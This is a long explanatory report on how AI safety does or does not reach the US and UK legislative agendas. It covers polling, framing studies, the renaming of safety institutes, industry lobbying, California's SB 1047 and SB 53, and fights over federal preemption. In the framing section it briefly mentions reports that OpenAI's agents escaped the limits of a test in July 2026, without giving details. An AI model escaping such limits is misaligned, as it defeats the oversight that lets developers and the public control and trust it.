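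AI does much worse on those questions. In another AP-NORC poll, from 8 to 12 October, about 4 in 10 registered voters wanted new laws regulating AI to be a high priority for the next Congress, compared with about 8 in 10 for the cost of living and 7 in 10 for ending the war with Iran (Sanders and Catalini, 2026, *Voters want the next Congress to focus on costs and Iran*). Four in ten is still respectable, and it matches the share who wanted investigations of the Trump administration, a subject that gets much more of Congress's time. But voters could pick as many priorities as they liked, and "new laws" could mean laws about jobs or fake videos as well as AI safety.

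Gallup asks people an open-ended question about the most important problem facing the country. In September 2026, Gallup's *Most Important Problem* found that 26 per cent named the government, 17 per cent the cost of living and 15 per cent the economy in general. Only 1 per cent named the advance of computers and technology. That figure may slightly understate concern about AI, because Gallup's table has no separate line for it and someone who fears losing a job to AI might answer "unemployment". Even so, the true share would have to be many times higher to put AI near the top.

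Congressional staff had a similar impression of voters. In Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026), an April survey of senior aides, 93 per cent named inflation and living costs among the three issues that would matter most in the midterm elections, and 6 per cent named AI or data centres. The survey came before the summer's incidents and warnings, but the aides' guesses still matter because aides help decide what their members work on.

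### Why a legislator may leave a popular worry alone

A member who wants to be re-elected has to estimate, at least roughly, how many votes each issue could change. In a made-up example, a district has 300,000 voters, and 73 per cent of them, or 219,000 people, are worried about AI and human survival. If 1 in 100 of those people would change their vote over it, the issue could change about 2,200 votes. A hospital that serves 30,000 of the district's voters may also close. If 1 in 5 of those voters would change their vote over the closure, it could change 6,000 votes, even though about seven times as many people worry about AI as the hospital serves.

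Parties may also find it harder to win votes on AI. In the September AP-NORC poll, 23 per cent of respondents trusted the Democrats more to handle AI, 21 per cent trusted the Republicans more, and 39 per cent trusted neither. A party with no advantage on an issue has little reason to campaign on it.

In the Quinnipiac University Poll, 86 per cent of respondents wanted AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development. Public concern on this scale makes it easy for legislators to vote for a safety bill if it reaches the floor, but does much less to get it there.

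A risk is also harder to get onto the agenda when it is uncertain, technical, shared by everyone and partly in the future. When experts disagree about whether a disaster will happen, an undecided committee can always ask for another study. Members who cannot judge the technical claims may prefer a subject they can discuss without looking foolish. And because a safer AI industry would protect every district about equally, no member has a special reason to pursue it for their constituents, and each can leave the work to somebody else, much as each developer can wait for a rival to pay for safety research.

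Legislators also get little credit for preventing a catastrophe, because voters don't see the harm that was avoided. Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra's *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (2009) compared US disaster spending with election results. It found that voters rewarded the president's party for relief money after a disaster but not for money spent on preparing for one, even though a dollar of preparation saved an estimated $15 in later damage. Preparing for a kind of accident that has never happened is likely to win even less credit, since floods and storms are familiar and people know roughly where they will strike.

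Some legislators work on AI safety regardless, because they think it is important or want to be known for it. They can keep the subject under discussion, but they need support from colleagues who are under no pressure to give it.

### Fake nudes, children and data centres

If this account is right, AI problems with visible victims and simple remedies should move faster. The TAKE IT DOWN Act fits this prediction. It criminalizes publishing intimate images of people without their consent, including images made with AI, and requires online platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a valid request. Teenage girls whose classmates had spread fake nude pictures of them campaigned for it. The Senate passed it without objection, the House passed it by 409 votes to 2, and President Trump signed it less than a year after senators first introduced it. In the states, laws on deepfakes (realistic fake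 images, video or audio) were the largest group of AI laws in 2025.

Bills with sympathetic victims can still fail, however. In July 2024 the Senate voted 91 to 3 for a package that included the Kids Online Safety Act, which would have made platforms take reasonable care to protect children from harms such as bullying and the promotion of eating disorders. Parents whose children had died campaigned for it too, but the House never voted on it before that Congress ended. The bill was much broader than the TAKE IT DOWN Act. Large technology companies opposed it, and civil liberties groups feared that platforms would remove lawful speech. By this comparison, a narrow duty to report AI incidents should be easier to pass than a licensing system for advanced models, even if the public is equally worried in both cases.

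Data centres, the buildings full of computers that run AI, had taken a prominent role in major political races by October 2026, as Ortutay and Sanders reported. EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026) mentions a poll in which 72 per cent opposed an AI data centre in their own community. People who live near a data centre can worry about noise, water and their electricity bills without any theory of how AI might go wrong. They can also complain to a local planning board, which may be able to refuse a permit without waiting for Congress. But a candidate can win their votes by opposing the data centre without taking a position on whether anyone should test the AI models it runs.

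## How the description of the problem changes who responds

People living near a proposed data centre hardly need anyone to describe the problem to them. Most questions about AI are less obvious, so the framing matters more. A frame identifies a cause, a victim and a remedy, and the remedy suggests which committee should deal with the matter and which experts it should call.

Four frames are common in American debates about AI. The table simplifies them.

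| Frame | What is wrong | Who loses | Usual remedy | Who gets called |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Innovation | Too little research, investment or skill | Firms and workers left behind | Research money, training, light rules | Science and commerce committees, companies |
| Competition | A rival, usually China, may get ahead | The country | Export controls, military AI | Armed services committees, defence officials |
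| Ethics | Biased or intrusive systems | People whom the systems misjudge or watch | Audits, disclosure, legal rights | Judiciary and labour committees, civil rights groups |
| Safety | Systems that help attackers or escape control | Potentially everyone | Tests before release, incident reports, limits | No obvious committee, AI researchers |

The reports that OpenAI's agents had escaped the limits of a test in July 2026 could fit any of these frames. A defence committee might ask whether Chinese agents can do the same, while a commerce committee might ask whether the news will deter customers. Neither would necessarily ask whether the company should have been running the agents at all.

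A frame can also help a policy monopoly, such as an agency and the industry it oversees, keep other people out. *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers* (Schiff, 2024) draws on older political science to argue that describing an issue in terms of who gains and who loses can bring more people into the debate.

Politicians who describe AI differently tend to propose different remedies. In *Meeting the Coming Wave*, Chueri and Törnberg (2026) studied speeches about AI and work in 33 parliaments. Conservative and liberal parties mostly described AI as an opportunity and called for investment, while the radical left mostly described it as a threat and called for regulation. Parties in government leaned towards opportunity and opposition parties towards threat, even after allowing for ideology, so being in power may itself affect how a party describes AI.

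### Five million tweets

Schiff asked whether the public can get its concerns about AI onto the congressional agenda, and whether this depends on how they are framed. The data, from January 2017 to December 2019, include about 4.9 million public tweets with the hashtag #AI, 1,477 tweets about AI by members of Congress, and 5,773 New York Times articles that mention artificial intelligence. Schiff listed words typical of the innovation, ethics and competition frames and counted a text under every frame whose words it contained.

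| Frame | Share of public tweets | Share of Congress's tweets | Share of newspaper articles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Innovation | 19% | 28% | 90% |
| Ethics | 5% | 28% | 68% |
| Competition | 4% | 13% | 69% |

The newspaper's percentages are high partly because articles are much longer than tweets and one matching word was enough to count. Ethics rose from almost none of Congress members' AI tweets in early 2017 to about half by the end of 2019, and competition rose from almost none to about a quarter.

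To look for influence, Schiff turned each collection into weekly counts. Comparing two counts directly would be misleading, because interest in AI was growing everywhere and any two growing series look related. Schiff therefore chose time-series models that account for each count's own trend and for the way one busy week tends to follow another, and used them to test whether Congress tweeted more than its own recent pattern would predict in weeks when the public also tweeted more.

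When public tweets on AI rose by one standard deviation, a measure of how much the weekly count typically varies, members of Congress posted 22.4 per cent more tweets on AI in the same week. For tweets about innovation, the increase was 20.2 per cent. The increases for ethics (13.1 per cent) and competition (3.7 per cent) were not statistically significant. If there were no link, chance would produce an increase at least as large as the one for ethics about 15 per cent of the time. Influence in the other direction was small, as a similar rise in Congress's tweets was associated with only 2.4 per cent more public tweets.

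These percentages represent small absolute changes. The 22.4 per cent rise is about one and a half extra tweets a week from the whole of Congress. Schiff measured it against a baseline of 6.66 tweets a week, but the 1,477 tweets over three years average about 9.5 a week. Against that average, the rise would be nearer 16 per cent.

The result does not prove that the public caused Congress to pay attention. A product launch or a scandal could have drawn both groups' attention to AI in the same week, and the models don't include such events. Schiff partly addressed this by modelling the public, Congress and the newspaper together to see whose attention changed first. Public tweets still preceded congressional ones, and they explained about 9 to 10 per cent of the variation in Congress's attention to AI. This makes it less likely that Congress was leading the public, but an outside event could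 still have reached the public a week before it reached Congress.

The difference between 20.2 and 13.1 per cent is small enough to be chance, so the study did not detect an effect for ethics, but that does not show that Congress ignores the public on the subject. People who put #AI in a tweet are also not typical of the public, and Schiff suspects that this explains their preference for innovation.

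Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) surveyed 14,239 adults in seven countries in December 2025 for *Governing Artificial Intelligence*. Each person chose between pairs of hypothetical regulatory proposals whose features varied at random. People chose proposals that put safety first 12 percentage points more often than ones that put innovation first, and the preference was statistically significant in every country except China. It was weaker among people with high incomes, degrees and professional jobs, a group that includes most legislators. "Safety" here meant public safety in workplaces, policing and war, which is much broader than preventing a catastrophe.

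Schiff's data also end three years before ChatGPT. Safety was then one concern among many within the ethics frame, and Schiff notes that a separate safety frame has since become popular. Nobody can tell from these tweets whether public alarm about losing control of AI influences Congress.

### Whether extinction crowds out everything else

Some critics object to the safety frame because they think talk of extinction distracts from harms that AI is already causing. In 2023 the editors of the journal *Nature* urged people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today", a line that *Big bang, low bar* quotes and disputes. According to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, the House of Lords similarly said that apocalyptic fears were exaggerated and must not distract policymakers, though it did not rule out catastrophe.

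The critics argue that attention is scarce, so time spent on a machine that might one day escape is taken from biased hiring software and fake pornography. Many add that the focus on future machines suits technology companies, which would presumably rather discuss a hypothetical system than the faults of a product already on sale. Some also object that talk of extinction feeds hype and investment.

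*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* finds that each step of this reasoning depends on a causal link that its supporters have not established. For example, ChatGPT alone could have caused the investment boom, which could then have made people worry about extinction. Even if the worry did increase investment, people would not necessarily have neglected present harms as a result.

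Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested the claim on the public in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They ran three online survey experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people, none of whom took part twice: 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June.

Hoes and Gilardi assigned each participant to one of four groups. One group read five headlines with opening lines about existential risks from AI, another read about immediate harms, a third read about benefits, and the control group read nothing. The headlines were real, but ChatGPT had rewritten them in the style of the New York Times so that differences in tone would not affect the answers. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how much they would matter.

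If the critics were right, people who had just read about extinction should have rated the immediate harms lower than the control group did. The existential headlines did make people more worried about catastrophe, raising their ratings of AI's capability to cause it by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. The results for immediate harms were mixed:

| Rating of immediate harms | Change after existential headlines | Significant after correction? |
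|---|---|---|
| Capability, February (1–5) | +0.18 | Yes |
| Capability, June (1–5) | +0.12 | No |
| Likelihood, May (1–10) | +0.36 | No |
| Likelihood, June (1–10) | +0.07 | No |
| Impact, May (1–10) | −0.42 | Narrowly not |
| Impact, June (1–10) | +0.11 | No |

Hoes and Gilardi tested many hypotheses, and the correction allows for the fact that some would appear to hold by chance. Only the fall in perceived impact in May supports the distraction claim, and it did not reappear in the larger June sample. In every group, people thought AI was both more able and more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones.

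These experiments are good evidence that a few alarming headlines do not make people forget about bias or job losses. They are weak evidence about the effect of years of such headlines, because participants answered straight after reading five. They also provide little evidence about legislatures, because a committee with limited time has to choose between risks that someone filling in a questionnaire could rate equally highly. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) similarly notes that the experiments leave open what happens to institutional agendas and funding.

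An experiment on legislatures would be hard to run, so the argument rests on weaker evidence. *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes*, an essay that welcomed the findings, argues that concern about one danger from AI usually adds to concern about others. Legislatures' actions fit this view better than the distraction claim. Congress passed the TAKE IT DOWN Act two years after the best-known warning about extinction, and British MPs talked mostly about present harms even in a debate on catastrophic ones. But nobody knows how many more laws on present harms would have passed if extinction had never come up.

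Campaigners who worry about catastrophe may have reason to talk more about present harms. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) argues that warnings of extinction have not produced lasting public pressure, partly because people avoid thinking about death. In message tests with 1,063 people, subjects such as jobs, relationships and mental health showed more promise. The risk is that legislators may address only the harm in the message. A law on chatbots and teenagers, for example, does not require anyone to test a model for dangerous abilities.

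### How a new subject becomes partisan

The wording of a problem also affects whether both parties vote for the remedy. *How New Issues Become Polarized*, by Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, combines a survey of American state legislators with a study of four AI laws that states passed between 2019 and 2022. It proposes four triggers that can set the parties against each other: how supporters define the problem, which policy tool they choose, who takes part in the debate, and which existing policy area the bill falls into.

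The survey followed an email experiment with state legislators. Jacobson and colleagues wrote to 7,355 of them in December 2021, and 129 offices in 44 states replied. Of these, 65 per cent thought it was better to start regulating AI than to wait, with no significant difference between the parties. When asked to choose, 76 per cent of Democrats and 70 per cent of Republicans said that AI's social and ethical risks were a major concern rather than something fairly easy to address.

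The agreement did not extend to details. Sixty-seven per cent of Democrats but only 38 per cent of Republicans chose formal regulation; most Republicans preferred lighter oversight or industry self-regulation. On autonomous weapons, 65 per cent of Democrats and 29 per cent of Republicans thought the risks outweighed the benefits. Republicans also gave much more weight to the views of private companies.

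The clearest example of supporters redefining a problem is Idaho's 2019 law on software that helps courts decide whether to release defendants before trial. Supporters first argued that the software could be racially biased, and opponents replied that the bias was theoretical or did not exist. The Republican sponsor then shifted the argument to secrecy, saying that the public should be able to see inside the "black box" whatever anyone thought about bias. Legislators dropped the requirement to show that the software was free of bias but kept the requirement to open it to inspection, and the amended bill passed unanimously.

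A trade association for companies that insure bail also helped to draft the bill, because software that got more defendants released without bail threatened its members' business. Republicans who would normally side with industry against regulation could therefore support the bill and still be siding with an industry.

In Illinois, the policy tool mattered more than how the problem was described. A 2019 law passed with support from both parties. It required employers to tell applicants and get their consent before using AI to assess video interviews. Two years later, legislators proposed that some employers who relied on AI also report the race of the people they interviewed and hired. The proposal had no enforcement provisions, but a small group of Republicans voted against it.

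In 2021 Colorado's legislature regulated the use of AI in insurance pricing. Insurers were on one side and civil rights and consumer groups on the other, no academics testified, and the vote followed party lines. In 2022 the legislature restricted facial recognition in schools and policing. Six academics supported the bill, only two witnesses opposed it, and several Republicans voted for it even though it was stricter than the 2021 bill. Jacobson and colleagues think it helped that the bill was partly about schools, because a bill about policing alone would have revived an old party quarrel. They use the term "subsystem shopping" to mean looking for the field of policy where a proposal will meet the least resistance.

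The comparison cannot separate these explanations, because the witnesses, the industry and the policy area all changed at once. The study also leaves out failed bills, where partisan conflict may have done the most damage. Fewer than 2 per cent of the legislators replied to the survey, and those who did were probably more interested in AI than their colleagues. All the evidence predates ChatGPT, and none of the four laws concerned catastrophic risk.

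With those limits in mind, the findings suggest that loss of control is a promising subject for bipartisan agreement, since it is new and has no obvious link to race or policing. The remedies are more likely to divide the parties. A new licensing agency, for example, would revive the argument about the size of government. Jacobson and colleagues also warn that easy agreement can be shallow. A Democrat may vote for a disclosure rule as a step towards tougher rules, while a Republican may vote for it hoping to prevent them.

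### The race with China

Describing AI as a competition with China already appeals to both parties. Schiff found this description in headline statements from a congressional defence task force, the White House science office and the AI caucus. It makes a stronger case for spending on AI than for restricting it, because a rule that slows American companies appears to help Chinese ones. Industry representatives frequently used this argument in the Senate's 2023 and 2024 hearings on AI oversight, according to *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026).

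The same language appears in official decisions. President Trump's November 2025 order launching the Genesis Mission, a programme to use AI in science, describes America as being "in a race for global technology dominance" (reproduced in Ballotpedia's *Executive Order*, 2025). The White House's June 2026 order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, credits America's lead partly to its refusal to burden the industry with regulation. It then justifies government involvement on security grounds, stating that advanced AI raises new national security concerns that agencies need to address together.

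Some researchers doubt that the race exists as Washington describes it. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) quotes Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh's conclusion that American-linked actors created almost all of the story that China is racing to build superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability). Chinese and American companies do compete to sell models, but that is different from racing for permanent dominance. The paper also warns that China may feel forced to race if the story takes hold. A frame can therefore help create the danger it describes, which makes it particularly hard for either government to drop.

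### From safety to security

In February 2025 Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Rishi Sunak had set it up in 2023 to study everything from bias and misinformation to "the most extreme risks of all", according to The Independent. Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, announced the new name at the Munich Security Conference. Days earlier, at a summit in Paris, the US vice-president, JD Vance, had said he was there to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety.

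The new description changed who worked with the institute. According to the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, the institute would set up a criminal misuse team with the Home Office and work with the defence ministry's science laboratory and the national cyber security agency. It would no longer focus on bias or freedom of speech. The AI Now Institute's *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition* criticised the turn towards defence, pointing out that putting advanced models into military systems creates its own security risks.

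For AI safety in the narrow sense, much less changed. Biological weapons and cyber-attacks stayed at the centre of the institute's work. In a letter to the chair of the Commons science committee ten days after the announcement, Kyle (2025) wrote that risks might come from "the models themselves" as well as from people misusing them, and that Britain must not ignore this. The institute mainly dropped subjects that count as safety only in the wide sense. Campaigners against biased software therefore lost an ally in government, though the institute arguably became a more focused ally for people worried about loss of control.

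The American change went further. In June 2025 the Commerce Department turned its AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI. In the department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), Lutnick complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security". The centre would still test models for cyber, biological and chemical dangers, under voluntary agreements with developers. But it would also be industry's main point of contact in government, assess the AI of rival countries, and resist "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology abroad.

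That last task is awkward for the centre, because the same small body now looks for dangers in American models and argues against foreign rules that might address some of them. But presenting its work as security may have helped it survive under an administration hostile to the word "safety", and Congress has since given it money. No one can say how much the name itself mattered in either country, because each government changed the name and the duties at the same time.

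The American centre has since changed its name again, from CAISI to CAISSI, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. In September 2026 Trump ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" wherever the law allows, citing the technology's "limitless opportunities". Hendrix (2026), in *Does the Trump Administration's Campaign to Rebrand AI as 'Super Intelligence' Matter?*, traces the idea to the president's complaint in July 2025 that "artificial" sounded wrong, and links it to the aim of dominating the field.

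In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that three of the centre's senior staff would transfer to the White House. By November, White House officials had asked staff at the centre to report to them informally, which raised concerns about its independence, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026).

The new vocabulary could make the safety frame harder to express. Campaigners and some legislators use "superintelligence" for a future system that might escape human control, and they want governments to treat it differently from ordinary software. An American official can now use the same word for a program that sorts email. Trump has not entirely dropped the older meaning. In December he said the technology "might be too super" at times and needs some care. Giella (2026) found in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion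 among federal agencies* that some agencies were still writing "AI". Researchers who measure official attention by keyword will have to search for both terms and work out which meaning of "superintelligence" each official intended.

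## How AI developers influence what legislators consider

Developers know the most about how their models work, and new rules affect them more directly than almost anyone else, so they supply much of what legislators hear about AI. Some of this contact is useful, since a committee writing a testing rule should talk to people who test models. Critics worry that such contact leads to regulatory capture, in which an industry steers public policy towards its own interests.

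*How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) counts a policy outcome as capture only if it goes against the public interest and industry influence brought it about. By that definition, a weak law that legislators would have passed anyway is not capture, and neither is a failed lobbying campaign. Most of the available figures, such as corporate lobbying spending, show only that companies tried to influence policy.

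There are still good reasons to expect some capture. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that regulation tends to drift towards what concentrated industries want, because they have more money than the general public and care more about each rule. Fast-changing technology makes this worse, since regulators depend on the companies for information. The paper uses this argument to warn lawmakers against hasty regulation, but the argument applies equally to inaction, because an industry that prefers no rules can use the same advantages to prevent them.

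### An early map of the channels

In January and February 2024, Wei and colleagues held 17 interviews with congressional staff, academics, think-tank researchers and others who work on AI policy. They showed each interviewee a list of ways companies can influence policy and asked which mattered most for AI.

| Channel | Interviews that mentioned it |
|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | 15 |
| Advocacy, such as private meetings and dinners | 13 |
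| Influence over academics | 10 |
| Withholding or selecting information | 9 |
| The status of executives and engineers | 7 |
| Influence over the media | 7 |
| Donations and gifts | 4 |
| Obstructing official procedures | 1 |

To shape the agenda, AI developers told policymakers that regulation would hand victory to China, steered them towards some risks and away from others, and drew them into technical details. One former congressional staffer compared the last tactic to arguing with the military about its own statistics.

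Most interviewees did not think industry had captured American AI policy. They mainly feared that companies would get weak rules or none. Only three discussed companies using regulation to hold back competitors, and one of those, an economist, thought the idea made little sense when training a model could cost a billion dollars. Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) have since used stronger language in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, describing the companies' control of narrative and regulation as a threat to the rule of law.

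The interviews record what informed people had noticed, which may differ from what worked. Wei and colleagues did not approach anyone working for a developer of general-purpose AI. The ranking is also dated, since donations came up as important in only four interviews and large sums of AI money have since gone into elections.

### Testimony and technical advice

Witnesses at committee hearings give members examples, vocabulary and sometimes a ready-made proposal. Rachel Leach's *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* examines this process in six "Oversight of AI" hearings that a Senate Judiciary subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024. The hearings produced about 15 hours of testimony on subjects from general regulation to journalism and faked election videos.

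Leach first sorted the witnesses by affiliation. The paper's text puts industry's share at ten of sixteen participants, but its appendix lists 21 witnesses. The appendix labels eight simply as "tech industry", including Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and executives from Microsoft, IBM and Nvidia. Another five had a past or present tie to the industry. Industry's share was therefore between 38 and 62 per cent, depending on whether it includes people such as William Saunders, who had left OpenAI and come to criticise it.

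Leach then went through the testimony statement by statement, usually about three lines at a time, and grouped passages that expressed the same underlying belief. Three beliefs came up often and went largely unchallenged:

- AI will bring enormous benefits.
- Nobody can stop its development.
- American companies are building AI that carries American values, so the country needs them to stay ahead.

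Some of the senators' remarks look like industry claims without the caveats. At the first hearing, Altman hoped that AI would one day help cure cancer but said that current systems could not do so. At the second, the subcommittee's chair, Richard Blumenthal, listed curing cancer among AI's "enormously productive uses". Blumenthal also said that a pause in AI development was not going to happen, although two of the three witnesses at that hearing, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, had signed an open letter calling for one.

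The order of the hearings weakens some of Leach's other examples. An Nvidia executive said at the third hearing that the AI genie was out of the bottle, but Senator Cory Booker had already used the same image at the first. Senator Chris Coons also talked about Chinese values in AI at the first hearing, before the chief executive of a deepfake-detection company warned against China's approach at the fifth. These senators may have picked up the ideas from companies in private, or both sides may have shared a much older American faith in technology. To tell the difference, a study would need to know what the senators believed beforehand.

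Testimony can also fail to produce laws, even when a famous witness asks for one. Altman proposed a federal agency to license the most capable models at the first hearing, but Congress has not created it.

Companies also give technical advice in writing, most visibly when federal agencies invite comments on a possible rule. In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) used a language model to extract the sources cited in 2,664 substantial comments on 40 AI-related proposals and requests for information. Businesses supplied less evidence than other commenters in comments of the same length, which suggests that they were not overwhelming officials with technical evidence. Universities, governments and civil society groups cited more research and law.

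Tran and colleagues conclude that there is little sign that comments alone produce capture. This helps correct the view that companies overwhelm regulators with the volume of their comments, but it does not show that companies lack influence. An agency may give more weight to one number from inside a company than to thirty academic references. Tran and colleagues also cite earlier research in which businesses had a disproportionate effect on final rules, and an analysis of 854 rules in which about two-thirds of agencies' references to comments came with no change to the binding text. All of this evidence concerns agencies, which must consider the comments they receive, whereas members of Congress can ignore anyone.

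### What lobbying money buys

A lobbyist meets legislators and their aides, explains how a bill would affect a client, and often suggests different wording. An overworked aide may welcome the help. Industry employed 85 per cent of the lobbyists who worked on AI in Washington in 2023, according to a count that Wei and colleagues cite, so the aide is likely to hear a company's suggestions first.

Companies that specialise in AI are spending far more on lobbying than they used to, although older technology companies still spend more. The table combines figures for the first half of 2026 from digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*, a Norwegian summary of a Financial Times report, with an estimate for Meta based on Stan's *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington* (2026).

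| Company | Federal lobbying, January–June 2026 |
|---|---|
| Meta | about $13M |
| Google | about $6.5M |
| Microsoft | about $5M |
| Anthropic | $3.53M |
| OpenAI | $2.22M |

Anthropic's lobbying spending had nearly tripled in a year and OpenAI's had nearly doubled, while Google's and Microsoft's had hardly changed. *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026) reports that Meta spent another $5.9 million in the third quarter. *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026), by POGO, a group that monitors the federal government, puts the combined third-quarter total for OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia at about $7.5 million, up 23 per cent on the second quarter. That implies a second-quarter total of about $6.1 million, but Stan's figures for the same three companies add up to $4.4 million. The two sources evidently count different things, so they can't be combined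 to measure how much spending rose.

These totals cover everything a company lobbies on. In the second quarter, OpenAI and Anthropic reported lobbying on cybersecurity, copyright, cloud computing and defence contracts, and nobody outside the companies knows how much they spent lobbying on safety rules. Higher spending also does not show that lobbyists put AI on the agenda. POGO links the increase to public criticism and the growing prospect of regulation, so the companies may have been responding to attention legislators were already giving AI.

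Lobbying leaves better evidence when a company asks in writing for a specific change and legislators then make it, as happened in California in 2024.

### California's two bills

Senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047 would have applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to write a safety plan, be able to shut the model down, and take reasonable care to prevent catastrophes such as mass deaths or at least $500 million in damage. Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed the bill. OpenAI argued that it would drive talent out of California and that such rules should come from the federal government.

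Anthropic said it would support the bill if legislators changed it. Among other things, it asked them to drop a proposed state agency and to stop the attorney general from seeking penalties for poor precautions before any harm had occurred. In August 2024 the legislature removed the agency and narrowed the attorney general's powers. Anthropic then told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs.

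This is good evidence that a developer changed a bill, but whether it is evidence of capture is debatable. A safety law that cannot be enforced before a disaster loses much of its point. Anthropic argued, however, that fixed rules for a young technology could require the wrong precautions. The changes may also have helped the bill pass the legislature, which approved it by a wide margin.

Newsom vetoed it that September. In his veto message, he objected that the bill singled out models by size and cost, although smaller ones could also be dangerous, and did not consider whether a model was used in a risky setting. Developers had made similar arguments, but so had prominent academics and several of California's Democrats in Congress, including Nancy Pelosi. No one can say whether Newsom would have signed the bill if the companies had not objected.

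After the veto, Newsom asked a group of experts for advice. In 2025 Wiener introduced a new bill, SB 53, which relied much more on disclosure, and Newsom signed it that September.

| | SB 1047 (2024) | SB 53 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Main duty | Take reasonable care to prevent catastrophe | Publish a safety framework and follow it |
| Ability to shut the model down | Required | Not required |
| Outside audits | Yearly from 2026 | None |
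| Reporting a safety incident | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger |
| Largest penalty | 10% of the computing cost of training, 30% for repeats | $1 million per violation |

SB 1047 would have set a maximum penalty of $10 million for a first violation involving a model that cost $100 million in computing power to train, ten times the maximum under SB 53. Anthropic endorsed SB 53. OpenAI asked Newsom to treat companies as complying if they had already signed up to certain federal or European arrangements.

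### From voluntary promise to legal duty

SB 53 also shows how voluntary commitments can influence legislation. In 2023, Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, which ties safeguards to a model's abilities. That year, leading developers also promised the White House that they would test models before release, and most of them later published their own safety frameworks. Some experts interviewed by Wei and colleagues thought that such promises effectively set the agenda for regulation. The promises give legislators a ready proposal, and Kingdon thought government could not act on a problem without one. They also give legislators a reason to wait, since the companies already seem to be doing something.

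Two years later, California required large developers to publish the kind of document that most of them were already publishing. This can be progress, because a company can quietly weaken a promise but risks a penalty if it breaks a law. But the promises may also have limited what the law required. An earlier draft of the law, SB 53, required outside audits, which few developers had volunteered for, and legislators removed that requirement before the final vote.

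One bill in California is not enough to show that developers' promises limit what legislators require, because nobody can observe what the state would have passed without those promises. It would be useful to compare subjects on which companies had made commitments with similar subjects on which they had not. If laws consistently went no further than existing promises, that would be fairly strong evidence of such a limit.

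### Who gets to decide

Companies that dislike state laws can also try to stop states from making them. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed President Trump's large tax and spending bill by a single vote. The bill included a ten-year ban on enforcing most state and local laws regulating AI. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Republican who had voted for the bill, said afterwards that she had not known the ban was in it.

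Congress was considering the bill under a budget procedure that requires only a simple majority in the Senate, instead of the usual 60 votes, but excludes provisions with little connection to the budget. Ted Cruz, who chaired the Senate Commerce Committee, therefore rewrote the ban as a condition on federal broadband money.

Large technology companies and investors lobbied for a proposed ten-year federal ban on state AI regulation. OpenAI had already asked the White House for federal rules that would override state ones. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, publicly opposed the ban as too blunt for a technology changing so fast. State officials from both parties also objected, including many Republican governors and attorneys general. Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee, where a state law protects musicians from AI imitations, agreed with Senator Ted Cruz on a five-year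 version with exceptions. She then withdrew her support, and on 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban from the budget bill.

The vote was a serious defeat for the ban's supporters, but it overstates the opposition. Once the compromise had collapsed, senators who still wanted to override state laws had little reason to delay a huge tax bill for a provision that was going to fail, and Cruz also voted to remove it. The vote does show that industry support was not enough to pass the ban, even with a popular procedure and the president's party in control of both chambers.

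Late in 2025, supporters tried again and failed to attach a ban to the annual defence bill. In December, Trump signed an order in which he directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold broadband money from some states. An order cannot cancel a state law by itself, so he also asked advisers to draft legislation for a single national standard. Under the order, this proposal should not override state laws on certain subjects, including child safety.

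By then, preemption meant replacing state laws as well as banning them, so its effect on AI safety depended on the replacement. A strict national reporting rule could protect more people than SB 53 and save companies the cost of dealing with fifty legislatures, but a weak one would remove existing protections and leave only Congress able to restore them. Congress passes a much smaller share of its AI bills than the states do.

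### Campaign money in the 2026 midterms

A month after the 99 to 1 vote, investors and AI executives launched Leading the Future, a network of super PACs. These are political committees that can spend unlimited sums on elections as long as they do not coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future wants light regulation and one national law that overrides state laws. The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave $25 million each, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, were also among the largest donors.

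A rival network, Public First, supports stronger safeguards and has substantial backing from Anthropic. Amodei gave it $1 million, according to *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026). Anthropic also gave millions to an associated nonprofit on condition that the money not be spent on elections. *Anthropic splashes out $40M in fight over AI regulations in Congress* (Earle, 2026) puts the company's donations at $40 million.

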